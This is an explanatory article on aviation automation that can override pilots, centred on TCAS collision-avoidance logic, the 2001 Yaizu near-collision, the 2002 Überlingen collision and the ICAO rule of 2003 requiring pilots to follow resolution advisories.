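# Aviation automation that overrides pilots: TCAS after Überlingen, automatic ground collision avoidance and flight-envelope protection

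## How the systems work and how much authority each one has

Pilots may usually weigh a cockpit warning and set it aside, but in a few situations a machine's decision takes priority over a human's. The best-known case is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft from on board and tells the crew to climb or descend when there is a threat of collision. Since 2003, international procedures have directed pilots to follow TCAS even when an air traffic controller says the opposite. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies some fighters away from the ground without any action by the pilot. Flight-envelope protection, part of the flight-control software in some airliners, blocks commands that would stall or overstress the aircraft.

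### The layers that keep aircraft apart

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil flying, divides collision prevention into three layers. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, describes all three. The first is planning, in which designers lay out the airspace and flow managers keep any part of it from getting too crowded. For example, eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). In the second layer, controllers radio instructions to pilots to keep aircraft a set minimum distance apart. The third, collision avoidance, is for when planning and control have both failed. It includes an alarm on the controller's screen, the pilots' own lookout, and TCAS.

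Looking out for other aircraft is the oldest of these defences, but it is weak at jet speeds. Two airliners flying head-on can close at 900 knots, so a pilot who spots the other aircraft three nautical miles away has twelve seconds before they meet. EUROCONTROL notes that a pilot who sees the other aircraft may still misjudge how it is moving, or may start a good manoeuvre that the other pilot then spoils.

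TCAS is the last layer of protection against a mid-air collision, so it has to work when air traffic control has failed. If it relied on the controller's radar, or on the clearance the controller had just given, it would repeat the controller's mistake. It therefore makes its own measurements and does not use clearances, the pilots' intentions or the route in the flight computer.

Because of this independence, TCAS cannot easily distinguish a fast-climbing jet whose crew means to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft from one that will keep climbing. EUROCONTROL reports that more than two-thirds of TCAS orders to manoeuvre in Europe come while the controller's minimum separation still holds. Some of these orders are nuisance activations (alerts that nobody needed), but others are necessary, since two fast aircraft on a collision course are still almost nine miles apart when TCAS acts.

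TCAS is not completely independent either, because it depends on the other aircraft's transponder, the radio unit that answers radar signals with the aircraft's identity and altitude. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet, both with TCAS, collided over Brazil after the Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing. All 154 people on the Boeing died.

### Where TCAS came from

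The airline industry began work on an airborne collision avoidance system in 1955. In a paper the next year, John Morrell, a scientist at the Bendix Aviation Corporation, proposed measuring danger in seconds rather than miles, by dividing the distance between two aircraft by the speed at which it shrinks. TCAS is still based on this idea. A month after the paper appeared, on 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. The crews had been steering around weather and never saw each other.

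The collision made the work more urgent, but a usable device took three more decades. Manufacturers built prototypes in the late 1960s and early 1970s that performed well in staged encounters. But according to *Introduction to TCAS II* (2011), a handbook from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the FAA and the airlines concluded that the prototypes would raise so many unnecessary alarms in the crowded air near airports that crews would stop trusting them. The prototypes also protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment. A design from the mid-1970s removed this limitation by picking up signals from the ordinary transponders that airliners, military aircraft and many light aircraft already had.

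In 1978 a light aircraft and an airliner collided over San Diego, killing 144 people, and in 1981 the FAA decided to develop an existing design into TCAS. The agency gave pilots access to the system's advice in stages. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours of scheduled service, with the displays hidden from the pilots while observers judged the alerts. In a second trial in 1987, which lasted about 1,200 hours, pilots could see the displays and were allowed to act on the alerts.

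By then a third collision had secured political support for requiring TCAS. On 31 August 1986 a light aircraft strayed into controlled airspace over Cerritos, California, and struck a DC-9, killing 82 people in the air and on the ground. Congress passed a law requiring TCAS on certain aircraft. In 1989 the FAA ordered it for every passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats in US airspace by the end of 1991, and Congress later moved the deadline to the end of 1993. European states agreed in 1995 on their own mandate, which from 1 January 2000 covered civil turbine aeroplanes that weighed more than 15,000 kilograms or had more than 30 passenger seats.

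### How TCAS arrives at an order

These mandates require TCAS II, which ICAO calls "ACAS II". Here, "TCAS" without a numeral means TCAS II. Its logic is a large set of hand-written rules, whereas engineers compute the logic of its successor family, ACAS X, by optimisation.

TCAS sends out radio queries, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. It calculates an aircraft's distance from the delay of the reply and reads the altitude from the reply itself. A directional antenna measures the bearing poorly, with an error that is typically within 5 degrees but can exceed 30. This is one reason TCAS orders climbs and descents but never turns. It queries distant aircraft every five seconds and close ones every second, and uses successive replies to calculate how fast the distance is shrinking and how fast the other aircraft is climbing or descending.

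It then estimates the time left until the closest point of approach, the moment at which the two aircraft are nearest to each other. In its simplest form the estimate, which engineers call tau, is

τ = 3,600 × r / v

where r is the distance in nautical miles, v the closing speed in knots and τ the time in seconds. The formula assumes the worst case, that the aircraft are on a collision course.

Tau alone can trigger an alert too late when two aircraft are closing slowly. At a closing speed of 60 knots, they would be less than 0.6 miles apart before tau fell to 35 seconds, and a slight turn could then bring them together with almost no warning. The designers therefore replaced the range r with r − D²/r, where D is a safety distance of 1.1 miles at airliner cruising heights. With this correction, the alert for the slow pair comes at about 1.4 miles. For a pair closing at 900 knots, it comes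 only half a second earlier than before.

A similar test applies to height. The other aircraft must either be close in altitude already or be about to reach the same altitude. Only when it meets both tests does TCAS raise an alert, and it has two kinds. A traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic") tells the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare, and the crew must not manoeuvre on it. A resolution advisory orders a vertical manoeuvre or forbids one. Above 20,000 feet the traffic advisory comes at 48 seconds and the resolution advisory at 35. Lower down, where aircraft fly closer together and more slowly, the FAA gives shorter times:

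| Own altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory (seconds) | Resolution advisory (seconds) | Vertical gap TCAS aims for (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 | none | none |
| 1,000 above ground to 2,350 above ground | 25 | 15 | 300 |
| 2,350 to 5,000 | 30 | 20 | 300 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 40 | 25 | 350 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 45 | 30 | 400 |
| 20,000 to 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 700 |

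The values in the table are nominal. If the other aircraft manoeuvres suddenly, a resolution advisory (from here on, "advisory") can come later than shown, or with no traffic advisory before it.

TCAS chooses the advisory in two steps. It first projects the effect of climbing and of descending, and normally takes the direction that leaves the larger gap at the closest point of approach. However, it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if the alternative still achieves the gap in the table. It then picks the mildest order in the chosen direction that achieves this gap. Katz and colleagues give an example with four downward options, ranging from limiting a climb to 500 feet per minute to descending at 2,500 feet per minute. TCAS picks the gentlest one that leaves the 400 feet required in the example.

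When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units must not send both crews the same way. The unit that first identifies the threat chooses a direction and transmits a restriction to the other, such as "do not pass above". The second unit must then choose the opposite direction, but it sets the strength of its own order. EUROCONTROL concedes that the usual term, "coordination", may mislead, because the units transmit their choices without negotiating. Occasionally, both units choose the same direction at the same instant. Each transponder has a unique numerical address, and the unit with the higher address then switches direction.

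However, two crews rarely have to act together. In about 80 per cent of the encounters EUROCONTROL counted, only one of the two aircraft received an advisory, and in 16 per cent both did.

TCAS repeats its calculation every second and can change its advisory. If the vertical gap between the aircraft is not growing fast enough, it strengthens the advisory, typically from 1,500 to 2,500 feet per minute ("Increase descent, increase descent"). If the original direction no longer works, usually because the other aircraft has moved the wrong way, TCAS reverses the advisory from climb to descent or descent to climb, and the voice adds "NOW". The designers allow the pilot five seconds to react to a first advisory but only two and a half to a strengthened or reversed one.

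TCAS could not reverse a climb or descend order in an encounter between two TCAS-equipped aircraft until version 7.0, whose standard dates from 1997. The 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, exposed a gap in the reversal logic. Once the aircraft are far enough apart, TCAS weakens the order to an instruction to level off, and when the danger has passed it announces "Clear of conflict".

### A worked example

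Suppose two airliners at 35,000 feet fly towards each other at 450 knots each. They close at 900 knots, so the traffic advisory comes when they are 12 nautical miles apart and the resolution advisory when they are 8.75 miles apart (900 × 35 / 3,600). TCAS orders one crew to climb.

The designers assume the pilot takes 5 of the 35 seconds to react, which leaves 30. The expected pull of 0.25 g adds about 8 feet per second of vertical speed every second, so the aircraft takes about 3.1 seconds to reach the target climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and rises 39 feet in that time. It then climbs steadily for the other 26.9 seconds and gains 672 feet more. The total of about 710 feet exceeds TCAS's 600-foot target at this height, even if the other aircraft stays level. If the other crew also receives an advisory and descends the same way, the gap is about 1,420 feet.

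However, a pilot who takes ten seconds to react instead of five gains only about 585 feet, which is short of the target. A pilot could easily spend those ten seconds reading a display, looking outside and asking a controller what is going on. If the second aircraft also climbs, with the same timing and at the same rate, the manoeuvre adds no separation. The order is most useful when both crews can count on each other to obey it at once, which is the basic argument for not leaving it to the pilot's discretion.

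### Four degrees of authority

A system's authority over a pilot depends on who moves the controls and whether the pilot may refuse. With an optional warning, the pilot flies the aircraft and may ignore the system. With a compulsory instruction, the pilot still flies, but the rules require the pilot to obey. In an automatic manoeuvre with override, the system flies the aircraft and the pilot can cancel the manoeuvre. A hard limit is a boundary that pilots cannot exceed in the normal mode of the flight controls, however hard they pull.

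TCAS issues compulsory instructions. Auto GCAS performs an automatic manoeuvre that the pilot can override. Flight-envelope protection is a hard limit in airliners whose software blocks the pilot's command outright. The simpler TCAS I, which US rules require on turbine-powered passenger aircraft with 11 to 30 seats, is an example of an optional warning because it gives only traffic advisories and leaves any manoeuvre to the crew. The scale ranks only how difficult it is to refuse each system. A hard limit may apply for a whole flight, whereas a TCAS advisory governs one aircraft's vertical speed for perhaps half a minute.

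Unlike the two stronger systems, TCAS does not ordinarily move the controls. Except on some Airbus aircraft, it has no connection to the autopilot, and a crew that receives an advisory first switches the autopilot off, then flies the manoeuvre by hand. TCAS overrides the pilot through a rule. According to EUROCONTROL, pilots must comply with an advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the crew has reported the advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. According to the FAA's account of the Überlingen accident, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the designers expected crews to act without asking the ground first.

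The FAA handbook nonetheless states that TCAS does not "alter or diminish" the pilot's basic authority to ensure a safe flight. That is hard to reconcile with a duty to obey, but it accurately describes the hardware, which does not resist a pilot who descends against a TCAS instruction to climb.

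## The 2001 near-collision in Japan and the 2002 Überlingen collision

Twice within seventeen months, an airline crew descended while TCAS was ordering it to climb. Each time, a controller had told the crew to descend, and the other aircraft was also descending because its crew was obeying TCAS. Over Japan in January 2001, the two aircraft missed each other by about 130 feet. Over southern Germany in July 2002, they collided, and all 71 people on board died. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), a conference paper by the ICAO secretariat, identifies two factors common to both events: a controller's instruction that conflicted with a TCAS advisory, and an opposite response by a crew, meaning a vertical manoeuvre contrary to the advisory.

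### Japan, 31 January 2001

Japan Airlines flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people on board, was climbing away from Tokyo towards Naha. Japan Airlines flight 958, a DC-10 with 250 on board, was cruising towards Tokyo from South Korea. Their routes crossed near the city of Yaizu. According to the Aviation Safety Network, a trainee controller cleared the 747 to 39,000 feet at 15:46 local time, and two minutes later the DC-10 reported at 37,000 feet. In its July 2002 report, Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission found that both the trainee and his supervisor had forgotten the DC-10.

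At 15:54 the trainee noticed the conflict. He should have told the DC-10 to descend, but he mixed up the flights and told Flight 907, the 747, to descend to 35,000 feet.

EUROCONTROL reconstructed what followed in its ACAS II Bulletin, *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022). The 747 was passing 36,900 feet, about ten miles from the DC-10 and on a nearly perpendicular track. As the controller spoke, TCAS ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. On the recording of the 747 pilot reading back the controller's instruction, TCAS can be heard in the background saying "Climb". He stopped climbing at 37,200 feet and began to descend.

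One reason was that he could see the DC-10's contrail and judged that a descent would take him clear of it. The other was that he wrongly believed the controller had taken the DC-10 into account, when the controller had in fact confused the two aircraft. Had the controller used the right flight number, the order would have matched the one TCAS was giving the DC-10.

The DC-10's crew obeyed TCAS. They disconnected the autopilot, cut the power to idle and descended. When TCAS strengthened the order fifteen seconds later, they extended the speed brakes to descend faster. The control centre told the DC-10 to turn, ordered a nonexistent flight 957 to descend, and told the 747 to climb. After 31 seconds TCAS strengthened the 747's order to "Increase climb", but its crew kept descending. Visibility was excellent and each crew could see the other aircraft. At the last moment the DC-10's pilots pulled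 up and the 747's crew steepened their descent. The 747 passed under the DC-10 at 35,700 feet, 36 seconds after the first advisories, and the gap between them was roughly twice the 747's height.

The sudden manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously, and threw a drinks cart through the cabin ceiling. Nobody on the DC-10 was hurt. The investigators calculated that if the 747 had followed its climb order, it would have reached 37,800 feet by the closest point of approach, 800 feet above the DC-10's cruising altitude, even if the DC-10 had not descended.

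The Japanese commission made two recommendations to ICAO. The first was to amend the international operating procedures to tell pilots explicitly to comply with an advisory and to warn them of the dangers of doing the opposite. The second was to specify in the procedures when pilots should tell controllers that they were departing from an instruction. The commission's report is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision over Überlingen.

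### Überlingen: the last fifty seconds

On the night of 1 July 2002, Bashkirian Airlines flight 2937, a Tupolev Tu-154M, was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. DHL flight 611, a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots, was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet under Zurich air traffic control, and their paths crossed at right angles near Lake Constance. The timeline below comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by Germany's federal accident investigation bureau (BFU), which combined data from the flight recorders, the radio and radar recordings, and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

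| Time (UTC) | Distance apart (nautical miles) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 9.9 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory. |
| 21:34:49 | 8.5 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet and to "expedite". |
| 21:34:56 | 7.1 | The controller finishes and the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down. TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
| 21:35:03 | 5.7 | The controller repeats the order to descend. |
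| 21:35:10 | 4.3 | TCAS strengthens the Boeing's order to "Increase descent". |
| 21:35:13 | 3.7 | The controller tells the Tupolev that the other aircraft is ahead to the right. It is ahead to the left. |
| 21:35:19 | 2.5 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent". The controller does not hear it. |
| 21:35:24 | 1.5 | TCAS strengthens the Tupolev's order to "Increase climb". |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

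Five men were in the Tupolev's cockpit. The commander was flying from the left seat, supervised by an instructor in the right seat. The instructor was the airline's chief pilot and, in the BFU's opinion, was in command. A copilot with no duties on this flight sat behind them. The crew had noticed the Boeing on the TCAS display 84 seconds before the traffic advisory and had been trying to work out where it was. The commander saw it through the window six seconds before the advisory.

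The crew was therefore expecting to have to avoid something when the controller spoke, and his instruction resolved the uncertainty. The instructor ordered the descent before the controller had finished. TCAS gave its order as the nose was going down, only seven seconds after the controller had started speaking. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

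The copilot objected at once that TCAS "says 'climb'". The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "Descend?" At 21:35:02 the pilot flying pulled the control column back, and the rate of descent stopped increasing. This may have been a late reaction to TCAS or to the copilot, but the BFU thinks he was only adjusting the descent. A second later the controller repeated his instruction because the crew had not acknowledged the first one. The BFU attributes their silence to the disagreement in the cockpit, which ended when the controller repeated the instruction. When TCAS strengthened its climb order at 21:35:24, the copilot pointed it out again, but nobody responded.

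The investigators could not establish why the instructor followed the controller instead of TCAS. They suggest that he may have had great confidence in controllers, doubted that an advisory allowed him to deviate from an air traffic clearance, or not known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the complementary order. The BFU also describes a steep authority gradient in the cockpit, which could have discouraged the other crew members from pressing their doubts.

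The Boeing's copilot had handed over control and gone to the lavatory twelve seconds before the traffic advisory. The captain switched off the autopilot within about two seconds of the TCAS order to descend and reached the required 1,500 feet per minute after twelve seconds. He could hear Zurich's transmissions to the Tupolev, but the TCAS order came during the last second of Zurich's first instruction, and the BFU thinks he probably never connected the two. The crew told Zurich about the descent as soon as the frequency was free, 23 seconds after the TCAS order. The BFU concluded that the Boeing's crew had reacted correctly.

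Seeing the other aircraft helped neither crew at Überlingen. The two were closing at about 710 knots, or 365 metres per second. The BFU calculated that when the Tupolev's commander first saw the Boeing, 56 seconds before the collision, it would have spanned 1.5 milliradians, the width of a 1.5-metre object one kilometre away. It spanned only 2.3 milliradians when TCAS gave its order and 10.4 eight seconds before impact. An aircraft on a collision course also stays at nearly the same bearing, so it does not seem to move across the window. On a moonless night at high altitude, the crews had nothing to judge its height against. The Japanese crews misjudged the situation even in good daylight, and the ACAS II Bulletin reports that their investigators considered a correct visual judgement practically impossible until the aircraft were very close.

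### The control room in Zurich

The controller intervened late because almost every safeguard around him had failed or was out of use. Two controllers were on duty that night, but one had gone to rest in a lounge at about 21:15, expecting to return in the morning. No official procedure provided for this, but management had tolerated it for years. The remaining controller had to plan the traffic, direct it by radar and take over some of the supervisor's work. One assistant stayed with him, but she had no authority to control aircraft.

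Technicians were also changing the computer systems to redraw the boundaries of the upper airspace. While they worked, the radar ran in a reduced mode. The minimum distance between aircraft rose from five to seven nautical miles, and the visual conflict alert did not work. The controller did not know the alert was off. According to the BFU, the alert would have appeared on his screens about two and a half minutes before the collision, and almost two minutes before he first told the Tupolev to descend.

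The main telephone system went out of service at 21:23, and the backup had a technical fault. A delayed Airbus A320 then arrived for the lakeside airport at Friedrichshafen. To handle it, the controller had to move to the next workstation, which had its own radio frequency and a radar picture at a different scale. He tried seven times to telephone the airport. At 21:33:24, a conflict alert was triggered at the German control centre in Karlsruhe, and controllers there tried eleven times to ring Zurich and warn him. The main telephone system was technically working again from 21:34:37, but nobody had told him, and he did not answer the calls that now came in.

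The controller would have had to order the Tupolev to descend by 21:33:49, one minute before he did, to preserve the required separation. Once he saw it descending, he considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus. An alert sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room noticed it. He also missed the Boeing crew's report of their TCAS descent because the Airbus called at the same time.

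The controller was also working from old information. His radar picture refreshed every twelve seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24. When he told the Tupolev that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, it was already at about 35,600. Although he could in principle see the wider traffic, in the last half-minute TCAS had better information about height and about what the other crew would probably do, because it updated every second and was linked to the other aircraft's unit.

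### Two crews, two manuals

Both airlines had trained their pilots on TCAS and given them written instructions. The BFU's extracts show how far these differed:

| | Boeing 757 operator | Tupolev operator |
|---|---|---|
| Response to an advisory | Start the manoeuvre immediately. | Climb or descend as indicated, under the heading "Recommendation to the crew". |
| Status of TCAS | Pilots may disregard an advisory only after positively identifying the other aircraft and being certain that no change of path is necessary. | Lookout and correct execution of controllers' instructions are the most important tools, and TCAS is an additional one. |
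| Opposite response | Never make one. | Prohibited. |
| Practical training | Flight simulator with TCAS. | Familiarisation aboard an aircraft, with no simulator. |

The FAA reports that both crews were following the procedures their companies had taught them, but this is fully true only of the Boeing's crew. The Tupolev's crew followed the part of its manual that gave priority to the controller, but broke the part that prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory. Once the controller had ordered a descent and TCAS a climb, the crew could not comply with both. Another passage in the manual suggested that TCAS would help to avoid a collision when the crew had no contact with air traffic control. A pilot who believed this had little reason to follow TCAS over a controller who was talking to him.

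Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, so the Tupolev's airline fitted it only to aircraft that flew to regions where it was mandatory. In the first half of 2002 the commander had made twelve such flights and the instructor four, and neither had ever received a real resolution advisory. The Boeing's captain had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator a week before the accident, but even his training had never included an advisory that contradicted a controller.

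The two manuals reflected confusion in the guidance from ICAO and the manufacturer. ICAO's operating procedures said that nothing in them should prevent pilots from exercising their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. An ICAO technical annex said that pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but the BFU thought the annex was a poor place for an instruction to pilots. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow it without delay when the two conflicted. A 1998 leaflet from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities said directly that a pilot who receives conflicting orders should follow the advisory. It had no legal force for either aircraft, because neither Russia nor Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, belonged to that organisation.

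### The causes, and what would have happened otherwise

The BFU named two immediate causes. Air traffic control did not notice the approaching conflict in time and ordered the descent when it could no longer guarantee the required separation. The Tupolev's crew followed that order and kept descending after TCAS issued a command to climb.

It identified three systemic causes behind these. Aviation authorities had not properly integrated TCAS into the rest of the aviation system, and the rules from ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Swiss air navigation company had not ensured that controllers staffed all open workstations through the night. Its management had also tolerated the practice of leaving one controller to work alone. The pilot's choice is one of the five causes listed, and three of the other four lie with air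 traffic control.

Specialists at EUROCONTROL ran three simulations of the encounter and found that the aircraft would have passed at a safe vertical distance if both crews had accurately followed their first TCAS advisories. That distance would have been roughly 1,400 feet, based on the worked example above.

The BFU also considered what would have happened if TCAS had not reacted. The controller's instruction, though late, would then have averted the collision. Recorded altitudes show that the Boeing had been cruising at 36,005 feet and the Tupolev was at 34,890 feet when they collided, so the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The instruction led to the collision only because TCAS also ordered the Boeing to descend. The gap in its reversal logic kept TCAS from reversing its orders.

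This second finding makes the case for TCAS less simple than the list of causes suggests. The Tupolev's instructor chose a manoeuvre that was dangerous only because the Boeing was also descending, and he had no reliable way of knowing that it was. The Boeing's captain had received no instruction from the controller to change altitude. A rule that put controllers above TCAS would not have prevented the collision, because the Tupolev would still have followed the controller's instruction to descend, and the Boeing, with only TCAS to go by, would still have descended too. In October 2002, well before it had finished its report, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller says.

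### What two accident reports can establish

These investigations provide strong evidence of a mechanism. Recorder data established the sequence at Überlingen to the second, and the physical explanation leaves little room for doubt. One crew obeyed TCAS and the other did the opposite, so both aircraft descended and neither manoeuvre created the separation it should have. Separate national authorities found the same pattern in two events that differed in airline, country, daylight and version of TCAS, so it is hard to dismiss Überlingen as a freak accident or attribute it to one airline's training.

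But neither report shows how often this happens, because investigators start from a collision or near-collision and work backwards. They do not normally open an inquiry of this size when a crew follows a controller against an advisory and passes safely, or when a crew obeys a needless advisory without harm. Without a count of those encounters, a rate cannot be calculated from the two accidents. Counting the crews who obeyed does not help either, because in each event one crew obeyed its advisory and the other did not.

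The selection of cases also skews the picture of controllers. Both cases became emergencies, and were investigated, because the controller had already lost track of an aircraft. Conflicts that a controller resolved in time, while TCAS added an unnecessary manoeuvre, would not appear in such a sample. The two reports therefore cannot show whether TCAS or the controller is right more often when they disagree, or whether obeying TCAS is the better policy on average.

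The claims about what would have happened are weaker evidence than the timelines. They depend on simulated pilots who respond promptly and accurately, and the crews who acted against TCAS did not respond that way. The BFU cited "general conviction", not the recordings, when it wrote that TCAS makes sense only if crews worldwide comply with it. To test that conviction, researchers needed large sets of encounters, including the many that ended without an accident.

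## The rule that pilots must obey the advisory

Regulators took eight years to go from allowing pilots to follow TCAS to requiring it. In 1995 the United States allowed pilots to depart from a controller's clearance when TCAS ordered a manoeuvre. In 1997 ICAO advised that pilots should follow the order even against a controller's instructions, but only in training guidance that it sent to governments. In 2003 it instructed pilots to do so.

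### The American permission of 1995

When airlines began fitting TCAS, US regulations let a pilot deviate from a clearance only in an emergency. The FAA at first promised not to take action against pilots who deviated in response to an advisory. The Air Transport Association, which represented the airlines, petitioned for a permanent change to the regulations. It argued that TCAS was an advisory system and that pilots should not need emergency powers to follow it.

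The FAA rule *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances* (1995) added a TCAS advisory to the accepted reasons for departing from a clearance. The rule, which took effect on 30 October 1995, required the pilot to notify the controller "as soon as possible" but did not require the pilot to follow the advisory.

The airlines expected the permission to save time, because crews would no longer pause to consider whether a manoeuvre called for declaring an emergency. The pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), also supported it. But both opposed the reporting requirement. ALPA feared that it would press pilots to use the radio when they needed all their attention for the other aircraft and the manoeuvre, and that crews who failed to report might face enforcement. The FAA kept the requirement because controllers need to know quickly when an aircraft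 has left its clearance, but explained that crews could manoeuvre before reporting.

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, opposed the change and argued that TCAS had made the air traffic system less safe. The FAA objected that the union had offered no specific instances, although the FAA's own notice described 16 encounters over two years in which TCAS had directed pilots through each other's altitudes when they were already due to level off safely, 1,000 feet apart. The FAA had required operators to install new software by the end of 1994 that would have prevented all 16 crossings. It also cited a captain who credited TCAS with saving nearly 700 people in two Boeing 747s over the Pacific. Neither side compared the collisions TCAS prevented with the risks it created.

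### What ICAO had said before Überlingen

ICAO had addressed conflicts between TCAS and controllers before the Überlingen collision, although a common account holds that international rules did not cover them. Its proposed training objectives of 8 August 1997, which it reprinted in *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), state that if a controller's instruction and a resolution advisory (RA) conflict, "the pilot should follow the RA". Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012) therefore needs correcting where it describes ICAO's regulations as "silent on the subject". It also states that US regulations clearly told pilots to follow TCAS, but the US regulation only permitted them to do so, and separate FAA guidance advised them to respond at once.

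According to the 1997 objectives, a pilot who ignores an advisory leaves the other aircraft less well protected than if the pilot's own aircraft had no TCAS, because two TCAS units restrict each other's choice of direction. ICAO wanted airlines to specify in advance when crews need not follow an advisory, rather than leave this to each crew's discretion.

Still, the common account is partly right. The sentence about conflicting orders was the twelfth item in a list of skills that pilots had to demonstrate in training. ICAO's operating procedures, the natural place for such a rule, described TCAS information only as "intended to assist pilots" and did not rank it against a controller's instruction. The BFU used the 1997 objectives to assess both crews' training, yet concluded that ICAO's documents gave crews no clear directive on contradictory orders.

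Without a firm rule, airlines set their own priorities. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin* (2002), prepared before the Überlingen collision and issued just after it, describes an encounter that matches the 2001 near-collision in Japan. According to the bulletin, the 747 pilot's airline at the time gave manoeuvres based on visual contact priority over TCAS advisories. His decision to descend when he saw the DC-10 therefore followed company procedure.

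### The changes of 2002 and 2003

On 30 August 2002, two months after Überlingen, ICAO's Secretary General wrote to member states asking for urgent action. ICAO wanted national documents and airline manuals to stress that pilots should follow an advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. It also asked states to make airlines train and test their crews on this. The Secretary General quoted the 1997 sentence and explained that a controller may not know about an advisory and may contradict it by accident.

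In recommendation 18/2002, dated 1 October 2002, the BFU called on ICAO to amend its rules of the air (Annex 2), its standards for aircraft operation (Annex 6) and its Procedures for Air Navigation Services for aircraft operations (PANS-OPS). Under the amended rules, pilots would be "required to obey and follow" advisories, whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after them. At Überlingen, the controller's instruction had come before the advisory.

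ICAO's Council adopted an amendment to Annex 6 on 13 March 2003, applicable from 27 November that year. It required an airline's operations manual to include instructions and training requirements for using TCAS, and a note referred readers to PANS-OPS for the procedures. The order that pilots obey the advisory is in new PANS-OPS text, which the Council approved separately for use in 2003, and not in the Annex 6 amendment. ICAO reported wide support among states for these amendments and mentioned no change to Annex 2.

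### What pilots must do

Under the revised text of ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services*, pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction, and must tell the controller about the advisory as soon as their workload allows. If TCAS changes the advisory, they must promptly follow the new one. They may deviate from their path only as far as the advisory requires, and must return to their clearance once the conflict is over.

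Pilots may decline to follow an advisory if following it would be dangerous, but they may never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. A pilot who cannot safely climb may therefore stay level, but may not descend. EUROCONTROL's 2002 bulletin describes two Boeing 737s that received climb advisories at 37,000 feet, their maximum certified altitude. One pilot descended instead, towards an aircraft that was correctly descending on its own advisory. The other climbed only about 100 feet, but this still increased the separation.

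Doing nothing can also be an opposite response. ICAO warns that a "lack of manoeuvres" is dangerous if it leaves the aircraft moving against the advisory, as when a crew that is already descending keeps descending after an order to climb.

Warnings of a stall, ground proximity or windshear (a sudden change in wind) take priority over TCAS. According to ICAO's 1997 objectives, the equipment enforces part of this ranking by muting its spoken alerts and stopping resolution advisories while a ground-proximity or windshear warning is active.

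TCAS gives only vertical instructions, so a crew can often follow a controller's instruction to turn and a TCAS instruction to climb at the same time. The FAA tells pilots to follow both when a controller orders them to break off certain approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. If the turn keeps the aircraft from reaching the required vertical speed, the FAA advises them to stop turning.

The revised procedures also keep the older clause on pilots' "best judgement and full authority". Read literally, the clause could excuse any refusal to follow an advisory, including manoeuvring in the opposite direction. It fits the other provisions better if it protects only pilots who have a safety reason for not following the advisory, but the procedures do not include this limit explicitly.

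### What controllers must stop doing

Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". ICAO's procedures for controllers already contained a similar ban before Überlingen. Under the current text, which SKYbrary's *ACAS Regulation and Procedures* (2026) reproduces, the controller is also no longer responsible for separating the aircraft from others that its manoeuvre directly affects. The controller becomes responsible again when he or she acknowledges that the crew has resumed its clearance, or when the crew accepts a new one.

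The ban starts when the pilot reports the advisory, but the controller's responsibility can end earlier, when the aircraft leaves its clearance to follow TCAS. Before the report, the controller may not know about the advisory and may issue an instruction that contradicts it. The controller at Überlingen never heard the Boeing crew's report.

A controller can still contradict TCAS after a prompt report, because the ban on instructions covers only the aircraft whose pilot made the report. EUROCONTROL's bulletin describes an ATR 72 and a Boeing 737 flying head-on at the same altitude. The controller told the 737 to descend, and TCAS then ordered the 737 to climb and the ATR to descend. The ATR's pilot reported this at once, but the controller repeated the instruction to the 737, whose pilot obeyed it. The ATR had to descend much further than TCAS had first ordered, which brought it into conflict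 with a third aircraft. EUROCONTROL calculated that the ATR and the 737 would have passed 600 feet apart if the 737 had followed the TCAS order to climb.

### How binding the rule is

National or European law makes the order to obey TCAS binding on pilots, since ICAO does not regulate them directly. Member states must apply the standards in ICAO's annexes or notify it of any differences, and PANS-OPS has a lower status than those standards. Airlines put the order into practice through their manuals.

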